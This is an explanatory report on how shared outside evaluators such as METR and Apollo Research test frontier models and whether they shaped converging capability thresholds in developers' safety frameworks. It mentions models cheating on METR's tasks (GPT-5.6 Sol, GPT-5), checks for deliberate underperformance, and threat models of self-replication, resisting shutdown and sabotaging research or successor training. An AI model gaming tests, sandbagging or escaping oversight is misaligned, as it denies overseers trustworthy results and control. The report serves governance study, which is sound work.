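# Shared third-party evaluators and the convergence of AI capability thresholds

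## Who tests frontier models for several developers, and what a threshold is

The companies that build the most capable ("frontier") AI models test them for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or breaking into computer networks without human guidance. They do much of this testing themselves, but they also use third-party evaluators, outside organizations that test a company's models or review its risk assessments. A few of these evaluators work for several competing companies. METR and Apollo Research, for instance, have both tested models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. Over the same years, the companies' published policies on dangerous capabilities have become more similar, and the shared evaluators may or may not be part of the reason.

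A developer sets out such a policy in a safety framework. The framework contains capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous capability at which the developer has said it will require stronger safeguards or stop. OpenAI's is called the Preparedness Framework, Anthropic's the Responsible Scaling Policy, and Google DeepMind's the Frontier Safety Framework.

Developers publish a report with each model, called a system card, which includes safety test results. In the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI declared its newest flagship model the first of its models to reach the Critical level of cyber capability. By this OpenAI means that Astra, with the right tools and access, can find unknown security flaws and develop ways to exploit them across many well-protected systems, without a person guiding each step. At that level, OpenAI's framework requires safeguards even for use inside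 the company. OpenAI encrypted the stored versions of the model, isolated its systems more strictly, monitored the model's actions and written reasoning whenever it used tools, and introduced an alignment test that can block internal use. It also paused work that did not yet comply.

No step in this sequence requires OpenAI to bring in an outside evaluator. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) compares three developers' frameworks on this point. Anthropic and Google DeepMind provide for external evaluation "as appropriate", and OpenAI for independent evaluation "when available and feasible". Each developer therefore decides when to bring in an outsider. Law has begun to narrow that discretion. Companies that sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI commit to having qualified independent evaluators test their models, and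 Illinois' SB 315 requires large developers to have a third party audit their compliance every year.

### How an outside test runs

In June 2026, METR (2026) published its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI first gave METR access, through a programming interface, to the final version of the model and a "railfree" variant without the usual guard rails. METR could also read the model's raw chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. OpenAI also provided a setup guide and updated answers to a METR questionnaire.

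METR then ran its software tasks to estimate the model's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in skilled-human time, that a model completes with a stated probability, here 50%. The model cheated so often that the estimate depended heavily on how METR counted the cheating. The time horizon was about 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success, and METR trusts neither number. METR instead relied on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI supplied, and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. On that basis, METR's opinion was that the model did not meet the Critical threshold for AI self-improvement in OpenAI's framework.

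METR did the evaluation under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its post before publication. METR understood the review to cover only confidential information and says the review did not change its conclusions. METR also acknowledges that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions about risk that relied on non-public information, and it warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

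Outside evaluators often have little time with a model. SecureBio had access to two pre-release versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 from 2 to 9 April 2026, with the filters on biological content switched off. Apollo Research and the British government's AI Security Institute had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, according to *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026).

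Developers then include some of the results in the system card, in widely varying detail. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) found in *Frontier AI Auditing* that developers frequently mention outside evaluators only in general terms and give little detail on method. Evaluators sometimes provide the missing detail in their own reports.

The developer alone decides whether a model has met a threshold and whether to release it. When Anthropic assessed whether Claude Opus 4.6 could automate research, the model had reached the ceiling of most of the company's autonomy tests. Anthropic therefore relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. METR could only comment on that reasoning. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that the AI Security Institute could not verify that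 OpenAI's final safeguards for GPT-5.5 worked, and that OpenAI relied on its own testing campaigns instead. In *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment*, SecureBio also complains that companies often define the scope of testing themselves and that nothing requires them to act on what evaluators find.

### The evaluators

In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues described a field with a few government agencies and only a small number of specialised private evaluators, each usually concentrating on one kind of risk. They gave rough figures of probably a few hundred full-time employees in total, with 21 to 50 people at METR and 15 to 20 at Apollo Research. Staff of both organisations are among the paper's many authors, so the description comes partly from people within the field.

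METR is a non-profit that studies whether developers are on track to lose control of advanced AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks on a computer by themselves. It lists 15 evaluation reports between March 2023 and September 2026. It produced 12 in partnership with OpenAI or Anthropic, and three, on the Chinese models DeepSeek and Qwen, with no company involved. In early 2026, METR also ran a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI on the risks of companies' internal AI agents, which it published as the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026).

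Apollo Research tests models for scheming, which means covertly pursuing a goal that the developer or user did not intend. Apollo's page *A Science of Scheming* lists 16 contributions to system cards since August 2024, of which 12 were for OpenAI, three for Anthropic and one for Meta. The list includes Claude Opus 4.6, although Apollo declined to provide any formal assessment of that model.

SecureBio works on biological risk. It builds question sets and practical tasks, the best known of which is the Virology Capabilities Test, and assesses unreleased models. Mueller and Donoughe, who lead the organisation and its AI work, report in *2025 in Review* (2026) that Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and xAI have all cited SecureBio's tests in model cards or risk frameworks.

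Deloitte has owned Gryphon Scientific, a consultancy in the same field, since 2024. Gryphon's present role is harder to document. *SecureBio*, a second-hand digest of Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos Preview, lists Deloitte, SecureBio and the firm Signature Science as co-developers of a long virology exercise for AI agents.

Irregular tests models for offensive cyber capability. The Next Web's *OpenAI says it has overtaken Anthropic with a model* identifies Irregular as Anthropic's outside partner for cyber evaluations in 2026.

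The other two evaluators in the group are government bodies, Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (US CAISI). UK AISI has over 100 technical staff and £66 million a year, according to Brundage and colleagues, while US CAISI has considerably less. Both have tested OpenAI's and Anthropic's models before release. UK AISI and Apollo Research have since tested GPT-6 Astra, according to Futurum Group's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra*.

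| Evaluator | Risk area | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | Meta | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Autonomy, loss of control | 2023–2026 | 2023–2026 | 2026 (joint pilot) | 2026 (joint pilot) | METR; METR |
| Apollo Research | Scheming | 2024–2026 | 2025–2026 | not disclosed | 2026 | Apollo Research |
| SecureBio | Biology | 2026 | 2026 (co-developed tests) | tests cited by early 2026 | tests cited by early 2026 | SecureBio; Mueller and Donoughe; *SecureBio* |
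| Gryphon Scientific / Deloitte | Biology | – | 2026 (co-developed test) | not disclosed | – | *SecureBio* |
| Irregular | Cyber | – | 2026 | not disclosed | – | The Next Web |
| UK AISI | Cyber and safeguards, among others | by 2025; 2026 | by 2025 | not disclosed | – | Brundage and colleagues; Transformer |
| US CAISI | Risks tied to national security | by 2025 | by 2025 | not disclosed | – | Brundage and colleagues |

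The years mark documented work, which may not have been continuous. An evaluator marked "Not disclosed" may well have run a test, since Google DeepMind frequently refers to outside assessors without naming them. A dash means that the sources in the last column record nothing for that pair, but the two may still have worked together. Amazon and xAI have no column, although METR counts Amazon among its past partners in pilot risk assessments.

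### Who pays, and what METR claims for its tests

METR takes no compensation for its evaluations. It is funded mainly by donations, which it refuses from employees of frontier AI companies, and earns a small part of its income from a contract with the European AI Office. It does accept free access to models and free tokens, the units in which companies meter the use of a model. This free use can be worth a lot of money. METR (2026) disclosed that an intruder had spent three weeks using up about $600,000 worth of credits that a developer had given METR for free.

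SecureBio asks companies to cover the costs of some assessments and takes no funding for others. It discloses which assessments it was paid for and rules out any payment that depends on the results. Mueller and Donoughe report that several developers also license its tests, and that it received grants from the "Foundation Model Forum", presumably the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body. A third party that a developer pays to build, run or grade tests is a contractor, and an organisation can be a contractor in one project and an unpaid evaluator in the next. The terms seldom become public. Brundage and colleagues describe confidential contracts that each developer negotiates separately with each evaluator.

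An unpaid evaluator still depends on the developer's goodwill. In its 2026 pilot, METR let each company leave silently at any point before the company had approved non-public information for the report. METR also avoided inviting conspicuous comparisons between companies, and sometimes left out unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor very relevant. METR says it made these choices because it needs good working relations. It still had more freedom than in earlier engagements, because the companies had no right to approve the final publication.

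In March 2023, METR, then a team within the Alignment Research Center, examined versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude. Outsiders came to call these exercises audits, but METR has consistently claimed less for them, saying that nobody should consider it to have audited either model. It called them informal pilots of what an audit might involve, or research collaborations. The team had no right to disclose its findings outside the companies, and there was no formal expectation that the findings would inform a release. It could not fine-tune GPT-4 (train it further for the purpose of a test) and did not have the version that OpenAI eventually released. Because the tests carried no formal weight in a developer's decision, they are unlikely to have set a standard across the industry, though they may still have shaped how people thought.

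METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) describes a later and more extensive step, its review of Anthropic's pilot report on sabotage risk. Brundage and colleagues count this review among the first audits at the lowest of their four levels of assurance. In March 2026 a METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its internal agents. That summer, METR and Redwood Research spent six days on site at OpenAI investigating an incident.

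### What can pass from one developer to another

An evaluator with several clients could transfer policy text, threat models, tests, and implicit pass criteria from one client to another. Evidence that one of these was transferred is not evidence that the others were.

Policy text is the easiest to trace because developers publish it. METR says that it prototyped scaling planned safeguards to measured capabilities, and that many developers have since adopted policies based on this approach. Even if that is entirely true, developers that adopt the same policy structure can still choose which harms to cover and what capability levels to set.

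A threat model is a stated account of who could cause which harm, by what steps, and where an AI model would help. Brundage and colleagues note that neither companies nor evaluators typically publish substantive threat models. Two developers could therefore be using the same one without outsiders being able to tell.

Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* lists SecureBio's virology test as one of the three public benchmarks that appear most often in the biorisk sections of model cards. However, SecureBio withholds one set of tasks from everyone, and for its private tests it gives companies overall scores but not the solutions.

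An implicit pass criterion is a result that people treat as reassuring or alarming although no published policy sets that level. Suppose two developers run the same virology test and both models outscore human specialists. One developer may add safeguards because of that score, while the other treats it as one piece of evidence among many. The shared test does not settle what counts as passing, which, according to Brundage and colleagues, is often implicit rather than codified. An evaluator who has seen many models' scores could convey which results seem worrying in a single conversation, and no document would record it.

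Confidentiality rules affect the four differently. According to METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026), only the researchers directly involved handle information about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by an animal codename. METR shares its own methods and tasks more widely and eventually publishes much of this work. Staff may also say that a company's framework lacks a component METR recommends, as long as they rely on public information. Under these rules, METR can openly share a test or a policy recommendation, but one developer's unpublished scores should not reach another.

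Evaluators that work with several developers might pass know-how between them. Brundage and colleagues count it as a benefit that auditors with several clients can spread good practice among them. Charnock and colleagues, writing about access for evaluators, list the inadvertent transfer of tacit knowledge between developers as a risk to intellectual property. Neither passage describes a recorded case.

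The central question is whether shared evaluators caused developers' thresholds to converge, meaning to become more similar in the harms named, the levels set, or the evidence accepted. Other causes could have produced the same similarity. Developers may have agreed on thresholds or tests with one another, directly or through a joint body. A company that writes its framework late can borrow from what its competitors have published. Staff move between developers, evaluators and governments and bring their views with them. Developers also have much the same evidence, since their models have similar abilities and they read the same research. Several of these causes may have operated at once, and each would leave somewhat different traces in drafts, contracts, system cards and dates.

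## METR's policy drafting and the if-then structure of safety frameworks

The capability thresholds in most safety frameworks work as if-then promises. METR, then called ARC Evals, set out this design in September 2023. Its *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* defined a responsible scaling policy as a developer's statement of which capabilities it can handle safely with its current protections, and the conditions under which it would be too dangerous to keep deploying models or making them more capable.

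ARC Evals illustrated the idea with a language model that could guide would-be terrorists through biology protocols. The developer would have to stop users, including its own staff, from getting that help. If it could not, it should not deploy the model, even internally. It would also have to protect the model's weights, the numbers produced by training, because anyone who stole them could run the model. If it could not protect them, it should stop developing further models of this kind until its security was good enough. Another illustration concerned "autonomous replication and adaptation", an AI agent's ability to acquire resources, copy itself and cope with new obstacles. ARC Evals was already building tests for this ability. It did not name a test score at which the safeguards would be required in either illustration.

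### Anthropic's first policy, component by component

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy took effect on 19 September 2023, a week before ARC Evals published its description, but Anthropic acknowledged ARC Evals' influence on it. In the policy, Anthropic (2023) placed its commitments "in the spirit of" the framework that ARC Evals and Paul Christiano, the founder of the Alignment Research Center, were developing, and thanked ARC Evals for substantial advice. In the accompanying announcement, Anthropic credited ARC Evals with originating the framework that "inspired our approach" and singled out its help with evaluations of autonomous capabilities. ARC Evals mentioned that it had been consulting with several parties. The ideas must therefore have reached Anthropic before either text was public.

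ARC Evals thought a good policy should cover five components: limits, protections, evaluation, response and accountability. Anthropic's policy covers all five, though it does not use them as headings.

Limits are the specific observations that would show that further scaling is, or might well be, unsafe. Anthropic expressed them as AI Safety Levels (ASLs) and placed its models of the time at ASL-2. A model would reach ASL-3 if it substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with search engines and textbooks, or if it showed early signs of autonomous replication, defined as a 50% aggregate success rate on a list of tasks. Anthropic developed the replication tests in consultation with Christiano and ARC Evals, and consulted biosecurity experts on biological weapons. ARC Evals' advice may therefore have affected the level of the replication threshold only, but it influenced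 the structure of the whole policy.

Protections are the safeguards that a given capability requires. Anthropic divided them into containment measures, which it must have before training or storing a model, and deployment measures, which it must have before anyone uses the model. ARC Evals divided protections the same way in its bioweapons example. For ASL-3 models, Anthropic promised security that would probably stop thieves without state backing. It also promised not to deploy such a model until leading experts had tried and failed to get its help in causing a catastrophe.

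ARC Evals used "evaluation" to mean procedures that catch warning signs promptly. Anthropic committed to testing its models every three months and after every fourfold increase in effective compute, which is roughly the computing power that training would have taken without improved methods. It designed the tests to trigger early, aiming for a sixfold margin in effective compute between the warning level and the real danger. A model that crossed the warning level just after one test would be tested again at about four times the compute, still within the sixfold margin.

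Under "response," ARC Evals asked whether the developer was prepared to pause, and Anthropic said it was. If a model triggered a test before the next level's containment measures were ready, Anthropic would stop training and investigate. It could resume once it had put the measures in place, or had shown that the test was too cautious and built a better one. If a model had already passed the next level, Anthropic would lock down the weights, and its executives would consider deleting them.

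Anthropic committed to less accountability than ARC Evals had sought, which was for outsiders to be able to verify compliance and criticise the policy. Anthropic gave its board control over changes, appointed a Responsible Scaling Officer and promised to publish test results where possible. None of its eight procedural commitments provides for an outside audit.

The two texts also differ on what a developer may do if others scale dangerously. ARC Evals suggested an escape clause under which a developer could continue scaling if others' scaling created unacceptable risk and the developer had exhausted the alternatives, including intensive lobbying for regulation. The developer would have to state openly that its own scaling was no longer safe. Anthropic's 2023 clause was much narrower, covering only an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state scaling so recklessly that global catastrophe was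 imminent.

Anthropic later moved closer to ARC Evals' wording. According to Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research institute GovAI, the second version of the policy let Anthropic lower its own safeguards whenever another actor was about to pass a threshold without equivalent ones. Anthropic would then also press the US government to regulate. ARC Evals' text was plausibly the model, but Anthropic did not say so. The idea could also have come through Holden Karnofsky, whom ARC Evals had thanked for help with its framing and language. Karnofsky (2026), in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, recalls developing and pitching the concept with METR in 2023 and advising Anthropic on its policy from about a year after its adoption, roughly when the second version appeared. He joined the company full-time in January 2025.

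### METR as adviser and drafter

G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, published its Frontier AI Safety Framework in February 2025. G42 says it built the framework on industry best practices and "in collaboration with SaferAI and METR". SaferAI is a French non-profit that works on AI risk management. In its press release, G42 said that the two organisations' insights had helped shape its governance and risk mitigation strategies, but it did not say that METR had chosen the thresholds.

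The list of harms gives some reason to doubt that it did. METR specialises in autonomy, yet G42's summary names biological threats and offensive cybersecurity as the capabilities to monitor and lists autonomous operation among "potential future additions". But the press release mentions thresholds for risks from autonomous decision-making, so the two accounts do not quite match. G42 also had its own reason to write a framework at that time. The National's *Abu Dhabi's G42 launches new AI safety framework amid global concern* (2025) connects the framework to a pledge the company made at the Seoul AI summit the year before.

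METR has also written a template, *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, for companies whose models are still well behind the best. Such a company starts with cheap benchmarks. Stricter rules take effect once its models score too high on general ability or on tests related to dangerous capabilities, or once it trains them specially on chemical or biological data. METR supplied reference scores from known models and human experts, but left blanks for the company's own limits and for the levels at which help with chemical or biological weapons, advanced cyberoffence and automated AI research would become hazardous.

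In the template's entry on chemical and biological weapons, a company fills in a capability level. It then needs security against most cybercriminals and insiders before it develops a model that reaches that level, and safeguards against misuse before it releases one. G42's summary also names biological weapons as a hazard and separates protection against misuse from protection against theft, grading each on four levels. Both documents therefore attach separate requirements for use and for security to a named hazard. They do not share a stated capability level, because METR left that space blank and G42's summary does not give one. It is also unclear whether G42 worked from this template, which is undated but cites a December 2024 publication, so it may be barely older than G42's framework.

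Other parts of the template suggest that METR collected rules from developers as well as supplying rules to them. Under the template, companies repeat their full evaluation after a fourfold increase in effective compute and at least every six months. Anthropic had used the fourfold interval since 2023 and lengthened its time interval from three months to six in October 2024. METR most likely took the schedule from Anthropic and offered it to smaller companies.

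METR also asked for more outside oversight than the leading developers have granted. In the template, a committee and an outside organisation together make the final decision on which dangerous capabilities a company can rule out, and a third party must approve the safety argument before the company scales up its leading model. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision on the company's risk reports.

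In 2025, METR turned to helping companies comply with regulation. Its *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), an earlier edition of which also came out in French and Chinese, is written from the point of view of an imaginary developer. It draws mainly on the European Union's code of practice and is in the public domain. This time METR filled in sample capability levels. For cyberattacks, the level is a 50% success rate on challenges that take a median human expert eight hours. For AI research, a model reaches the level if it completes realistic machine-learning projects of at least eight hours with 50% reliability, or if it more than doubles the speed of researchers' work.

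For biology, METR based the sample level on decisions developers had already made. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had each added safeguards to a model as a precaution, because it might have crossed the company's own biological threshold. METR proposed presuming that any model with similar scores on biological benchmarks had also reached the sample level, unless better evidence showed otherwise. A company that used this passage would adopt its competitors' judgement of which scores are worrying, without needing an agreement with them. An evaluator's draft can therefore spread threshold levels between companies as well as the structure of their policies, at least in principle.

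METR strongly cautioned that developers should feel free to choose other levels and that the safeguards might not be sufficient. The November 2025 edition marks the passages that come from the European code or from California's SB 53. In that edition, METR added that the text did not represent what it would recommend in the absence of regulation. If several companies used the draft, the resulting similarity would be due at least as much to the law as to METR.

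### Acknowledgements in other frameworks

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve published frameworks. Among their developers, Anthropic and G42 have publicly credited METR with a part in the drafting. The opening of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0* names no outside contributor, but this is only weak evidence that there was none, because such credits often appear in a footnote or at the end. It is not established whether Magic, Amazon or the other seven developers (OpenAI, Naver, Meta, Cohere, Microsoft, xAI and NVIDIA) credit METR with help on their frameworks. A developer may also have taken advice without mentioning it, or used METR's published texts without any contact.

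Williams and Freund offer a simpler explanation for much of the similarity. Anthropic published the first framework of this kind, eleven other companies followed, and many modelled theirs on Anthropic's. A company that copied Anthropic would have adopted ARC Evals' structure indirectly.

### What Anthropic kept in 2026

Until early 2026, Anthropic presented its policy as a promise about its own conduct. In the May 2025 version, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), it repeated its public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable. It dropped that commitment in version 3.0, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February 2026.

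The response component changed the most of ARC Evals' five. Anthropic now promises to delay development or deployment only for models that could dramatically accelerate research, and only in certain circumstances. If it has a significant lead in developing such a model, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If it has strong evidence that all its competitors at that level can make such an argument, it will wait until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs. Otherwise it can go ahead, but it must publish its reasoning.

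Anthropic still attaches safeguards to each capability threshold, but it now lists two sets of them. The first set is what it plans to do regardless of what its competitors do, such as keeping its ASL-3 protections against chemical and biological weapons. The second is what it thinks the whole industry should do, including much stronger security. Anthropic says it cannot commit to the industry-wide measures alone.

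Anthropic had loosened the evaluation component earlier, in October 2024, when it replaced tests specified in advance with a duty to argue that a model was sufficiently far from each threshold, because fixed tests could miss new risks or be too cautious. It now believes it cannot say in much detail beforehand which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold. Whether the condition in the if-then promise has been met is therefore a matter of judgement, and the result of a shared test is less decisive than it would have been under the first policy.

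Accountability, the weakest component in 2023, has since become stronger. Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months and commissions an outside review of its procedural compliance about once a year. It must also obtain an external review of any risk report that covers a highly capable model and is significantly redacted. The reviewer must not have a financial interest in Anthropic and may publish criticism if it protects confidential information. In April 2026, Anthropic (2026) gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees the company alongside the board, the power to request such reviews and approve the reviewer. METR advised on Anthropic's first policy and has since moved towards judging how well the company reasons under its rules, reviewing part of the February 2026 risk report.

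The harms covered have also changed. Williams and Freund note that Anthropic removed radiological and nuclear risks and its references to cyber operations, while METR's sample texts still include cyberattacks as a category. Anthropic added "high-stakes sabotage", in which an AI system with wide access interferes with, for example, the training of its successors. METR had included a similar sabotage tier in its example framework six months earlier. METR may have influenced Anthropic, but Anthropic does not credit METR with the idea. METR cites an earlier paper on scheming for its list of sabotage outcomes, so both may have drawn on the same research.

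Anthropic's main argument for the rewrite is that if one developer pauses and the others do not, those with the weakest protections set the pace. Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, also objects to the original design because ARC Evals' escape clause assumed that a developer would be able to see when risk had become unacceptable and say so. In May 2025, Anthropic activated its ASL-3 protections because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk was low. More than nine months later, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. Karnofsky expects developers to spend a long time in this grey zone, where a pause would persuade few people. He also describes pressures that distort risk assessment. Williams and Freund explain that a company has a reason not to declare a threshold reached if doing so would force it to adopt very costly safeguards or stop.

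Karnofsky says that a voluntary pause was never a core goal of responsible scaling policies. He wanted them to push companies to build safeguards, try out practices that regulators could adopt, and create common knowledge about the risks. His account deserves some caution because he is defending a change he led, and he presents these as his own goals, not METR's. The September 2023 text partly supports him because it contains the escape clause, but ARC Evals also made readiness to pause one of its five components and suggested that some capabilities might call for an indefinite pause. Zvi Mowshowitz sees a larger break. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he argues that Anthropic has basically given up on hard commitments and will now rely on arguments that it finds reasonable itself, though he welcomes its honesty about this.

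### Would developers have reached the design alone?

Tying precautions to the size of a hazard is not a new idea, and developers might have arrived at it without METR. Anthropic modelled its safety levels loosely on the US government's biosafety levels for dangerous biological materials and compared its policy with the testing of cars and aircraft before they reach the market. It also cited policy proposals from Britain, the EU and the United States as influences. ARC Evals credited many people with similar ideas and noted that a California state senator and Britain's technology secretary were already discussing responsible scaling.

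Some features of the 2023 design are less obvious. Biosafety levels cover existing pathogens, but Anthropic had to write rules for models that nobody had built, so it needed warning tests, a safety margin and a rule for stopping during training. A company focused only on product safety might have regulated a model's release and overlooked the danger of possessing it. Even so, competent security staff could have worked out most of this on their own.

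Anthropic's acknowledgements support the claim that ARC Evals shaped the first published framework and may well have led Anthropic to publish it sooner, but they don't show what Anthropic would have written a year later without help. Later companies could follow Anthropic's published policy without METR's help, so the similarity of their frameworks to Anthropic's is poor evidence that a shared evaluator spread the structure. G42 is the clearest case of METR advising a second developer directly, but by then several frameworks were available to copy.

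The argument from obviousness does not extend to numbers, since an if-then design does not require a 50% success rate or an eight-hour task. If several developers had adopted the same unusual number after working with METR, that would be much better evidence of its influence. Anthropic did not keep the one number in its first policy that came out of consultation with ARC Evals. In October 2024, it stopped treating the replication threshold as an automatic trigger because it had concluded that the capabilities it had described did not require ASL-3 safeguards.

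## METR's autonomy tests and the level that counts as too capable

In March 2023, METR's team tested whether GPT-4 and Claude could keep themselves running without human help. The threat model was autonomous replication, in which a model gets onto a rented server, earns money, buys more computing power, copies itself and becomes hard to switch off. The team let GPT-4 run code, write out its reasoning and hand work to copies of itself. It then gave GPT-4 parts of the scenario to attempt, such as installing a language model on a new server or hiring a person through TaskRabbit, an online marketplace for odd jobs. GPT-4 could not carry out the scenario. By August 2023 the team had twelve such tasks, and agents built on GPT-4 and Claude completed only the easiest.

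METR later gave more weight to a threat model in which AI systems do much of a developer's research. This threat does not depend on a system escaping. Each model would help build the next one faster, and dangerous abilities of any kind might appear before the developer had safeguards for them. The developers' frameworks also came to give this threat more weight.

| Date | METR | Developers' frameworks |
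|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | Tests GPT-4 and Claude for replication | – |
| September 2023 | Uses replication as an example in its policy proposal | Anthropic sets a replication threshold |
| December 2023 | – | OpenAI puts replication and autonomous AI research under one heading, "model autonomy" |
| May 2024 | – | Google DeepMind sets separate levels for autonomy and for machine-learning research |
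| October 2024 | – | Anthropic adds thresholds for AI research and stops treating replication as a trigger |
| November 2024 | Publishes RE-Bench, a test of AI research skills | – |
| February 2025 | – | Google DeepMind drops autonomy and keeps machine-learning research |
| April 2025 | – | OpenAI replaces "model autonomy" with "AI self-improvement" |

METR was ahead of the developers on replication, but the published record suggests it was not ahead on AI research. OpenAI's framework included autonomous research almost a year before RE-Bench came out, and Google DeepMind gave it its own category six months before. METR may have raised the subject in private, since it was working with OpenAI and Anthropic during 2024. But the worry that AI could speed up its own development is decades old, and all three developers could see their own engineers starting to rely on coding models. This shared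 evidence explains the developers' shift toward AI research at least as well as METR's influence does.

One detail of Anthropic's October 2024 policy does seem to resemble METR's approach. Anthropic added a checkpoint for testing a model's research abilities more thoroughly, set at the point where the model can do a wide range of software tasks that take a person two to eight hours. METR had by then begun to grade its tasks by how long they take people. Anthropic may have taken the unit from METR, although programming work is commonly measured in hours.

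### RE-Bench and other METR tasks in system cards

RE-Bench consists of seven open-ended problems in machine-learning engineering, such as making code run faster on a graphics chip. METR scores each result on a scale from a starting solution to a strong reference solution. In its 2024 results, the best AI agents scored about four times as high as human experts when both had two hours. With eight hours, the experts scored slightly higher than the agents, and with 32 hours they scored about twice as high. Whether a model outscores the experts therefore depends on the time allowed, and METR did not set a pass mark.

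Google DeepMind ran METR's RE-Bench on Gemini 2.5 Pro in 2025 to help decide whether the model had reached the company's capability level for machine-learning research, and concluded that it had not. Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4 a METR task that involves finding near-duplicate entries in a dataset. The task was one of the tests for the two-to-eight-hour checkpoint, which Anthropic used to decide whether to investigate further. OpenAI has mainly used its own research tests to place a model in its framework and has reported METR's findings as an outside assessment. Competing developers therefore used METR's tasks, but each set its own cut-off and used the result for a different decision.

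### How METR computes a time horizon

METR's time horizon gave developers a common scale, which RE-Bench alone could not provide. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains that METR needed one because models soon master any single benchmark, and scores on the harder test that replaces it cannot be compared with the old scores. METR therefore combined three sets of tasks. The easiest set has 66 software tasks that each take a person between one and 30 seconds, and the hardest is RE-Bench.

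METR times skilled people on the tasks, and the time they need serves as the measure of difficulty. Models then attempt the same tasks, and METR fits a logistic curve to their successes and failures:

P(success) = 1/(1 + exp(−b(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the model's time horizon and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and the probability of success is 50%, which is how METR defines the horizon. Because the curve uses logarithms, lengthening a task from one hour to two has the same effect on the model's odds of success as lengthening it from four hours to eight.

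If a model has a horizon of 320 minutes, a task that takes a person 80 minutes is a quarter as long as the horizon, so the base-2 logarithms of the two times differ by 2. With an illustrative b of 0.6, the model's probability of completing the task is 1/(1 + exp(−1.2)), or about 77%.

The horizon in this example is close to METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.5. The Decoder reported the first estimate as 4 hours and 49 minutes, and METR later raised it by 11%, to about 320 minutes. The Decoder also reported that Opus 4.5 had an 80% success rate on tasks of only 27 minutes. Those two published figures imply a b of about 0.4, and with that slope the success rate on the 80-minute task is about 69%.

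The gap between nearly five hours and 27 minutes matters for any threshold written in hours. Even if two developers used METR's tasks and set the same number of hours, one that required 80% reliability could let through a model that one requiring 50% would stop. METR's example framework of November 2025 specifies both the hours and the reliability, with a level of eight hours at 50%.

The estimates also depend on which tasks are in the set. When METR (2026) updated its tasks in January, GPT-5's estimated horizon rose by 55%, while the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%. The estimated doubling time for horizons since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty. If a developer had set a fixed limit in hours, a model could therefore have crossed it without any change in the model.

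METR has too few long tasks to measure the horizons of the strongest models precisely. The upper end of the range for Opus 4.5 was more than 20 hours, which METR attributed to limited test data. When METR checked whether the trend holds outside software, it found generally similar rates of improvement on nine benchmarks in areas such as mathematics, robotics and self-driving. However, horizons can differ between areas even when they grow at similar rates, and a developer cannot tell from a horizon measured on software tasks how well a model would run a research programme.

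### The level that would have worried METR

METR came closest to naming its own threshold for alarming capabilities in August 2025, when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5. It considered three dangers: automated AI research, rogue replication, and strategic sabotage, in which a model misleads researchers or spoils their work. For automated research, METR was worried about AI that would make AI researchers more than ten times as fast. It estimated GPT-5's time horizon at a little over two hours and thought that even the top of its uncertainty range was too short for any of the three dangers.

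A low score is reassuring only if the model was trying. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) describes two ways METR checked this for GPT-5. First, an AI system read GPT-5's reasoning, which helped METR decide that the model was probably not underperforming on purpose and also revealed many cases of cheating. Second, OpenAI filled in an "assurance checklist", and its answers made METR more confident that the results were not misleading. METR reached a similar conclusion about GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025, when it also considered modest further development over the following months.

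None of the three developers uses METR's tenfold level. Google DeepMind's first framework gave a threefold increase in the pace of algorithmic progress as an example. OpenAI's Critical level for AI self-improvement includes a model that produces a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and sustains that pace for several months. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports Anthropic's threshold as making as much progress in one year as the company would otherwise expect in two. Anthropic would also consider the threshold met if a single model could replace its entire research and engineering staff without costing much more than they do.

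METR's figure of ten measures the speed of researchers, while the developers' figures of two, three and five measure the speed of progress. Researchers who work ten times as fast may still have to wait for experiments to finish or for computing power to become available. METR's example framework also includes a doubling of the speed of researchers' work. Anthropic's level is a doubling of progress, which its policy warns "is not the same idea". The three developers now agree that automated research is a danger and measure it as a speed-up, but they have not agreed on a level. No published level can be traced to METR's reports on individual models.

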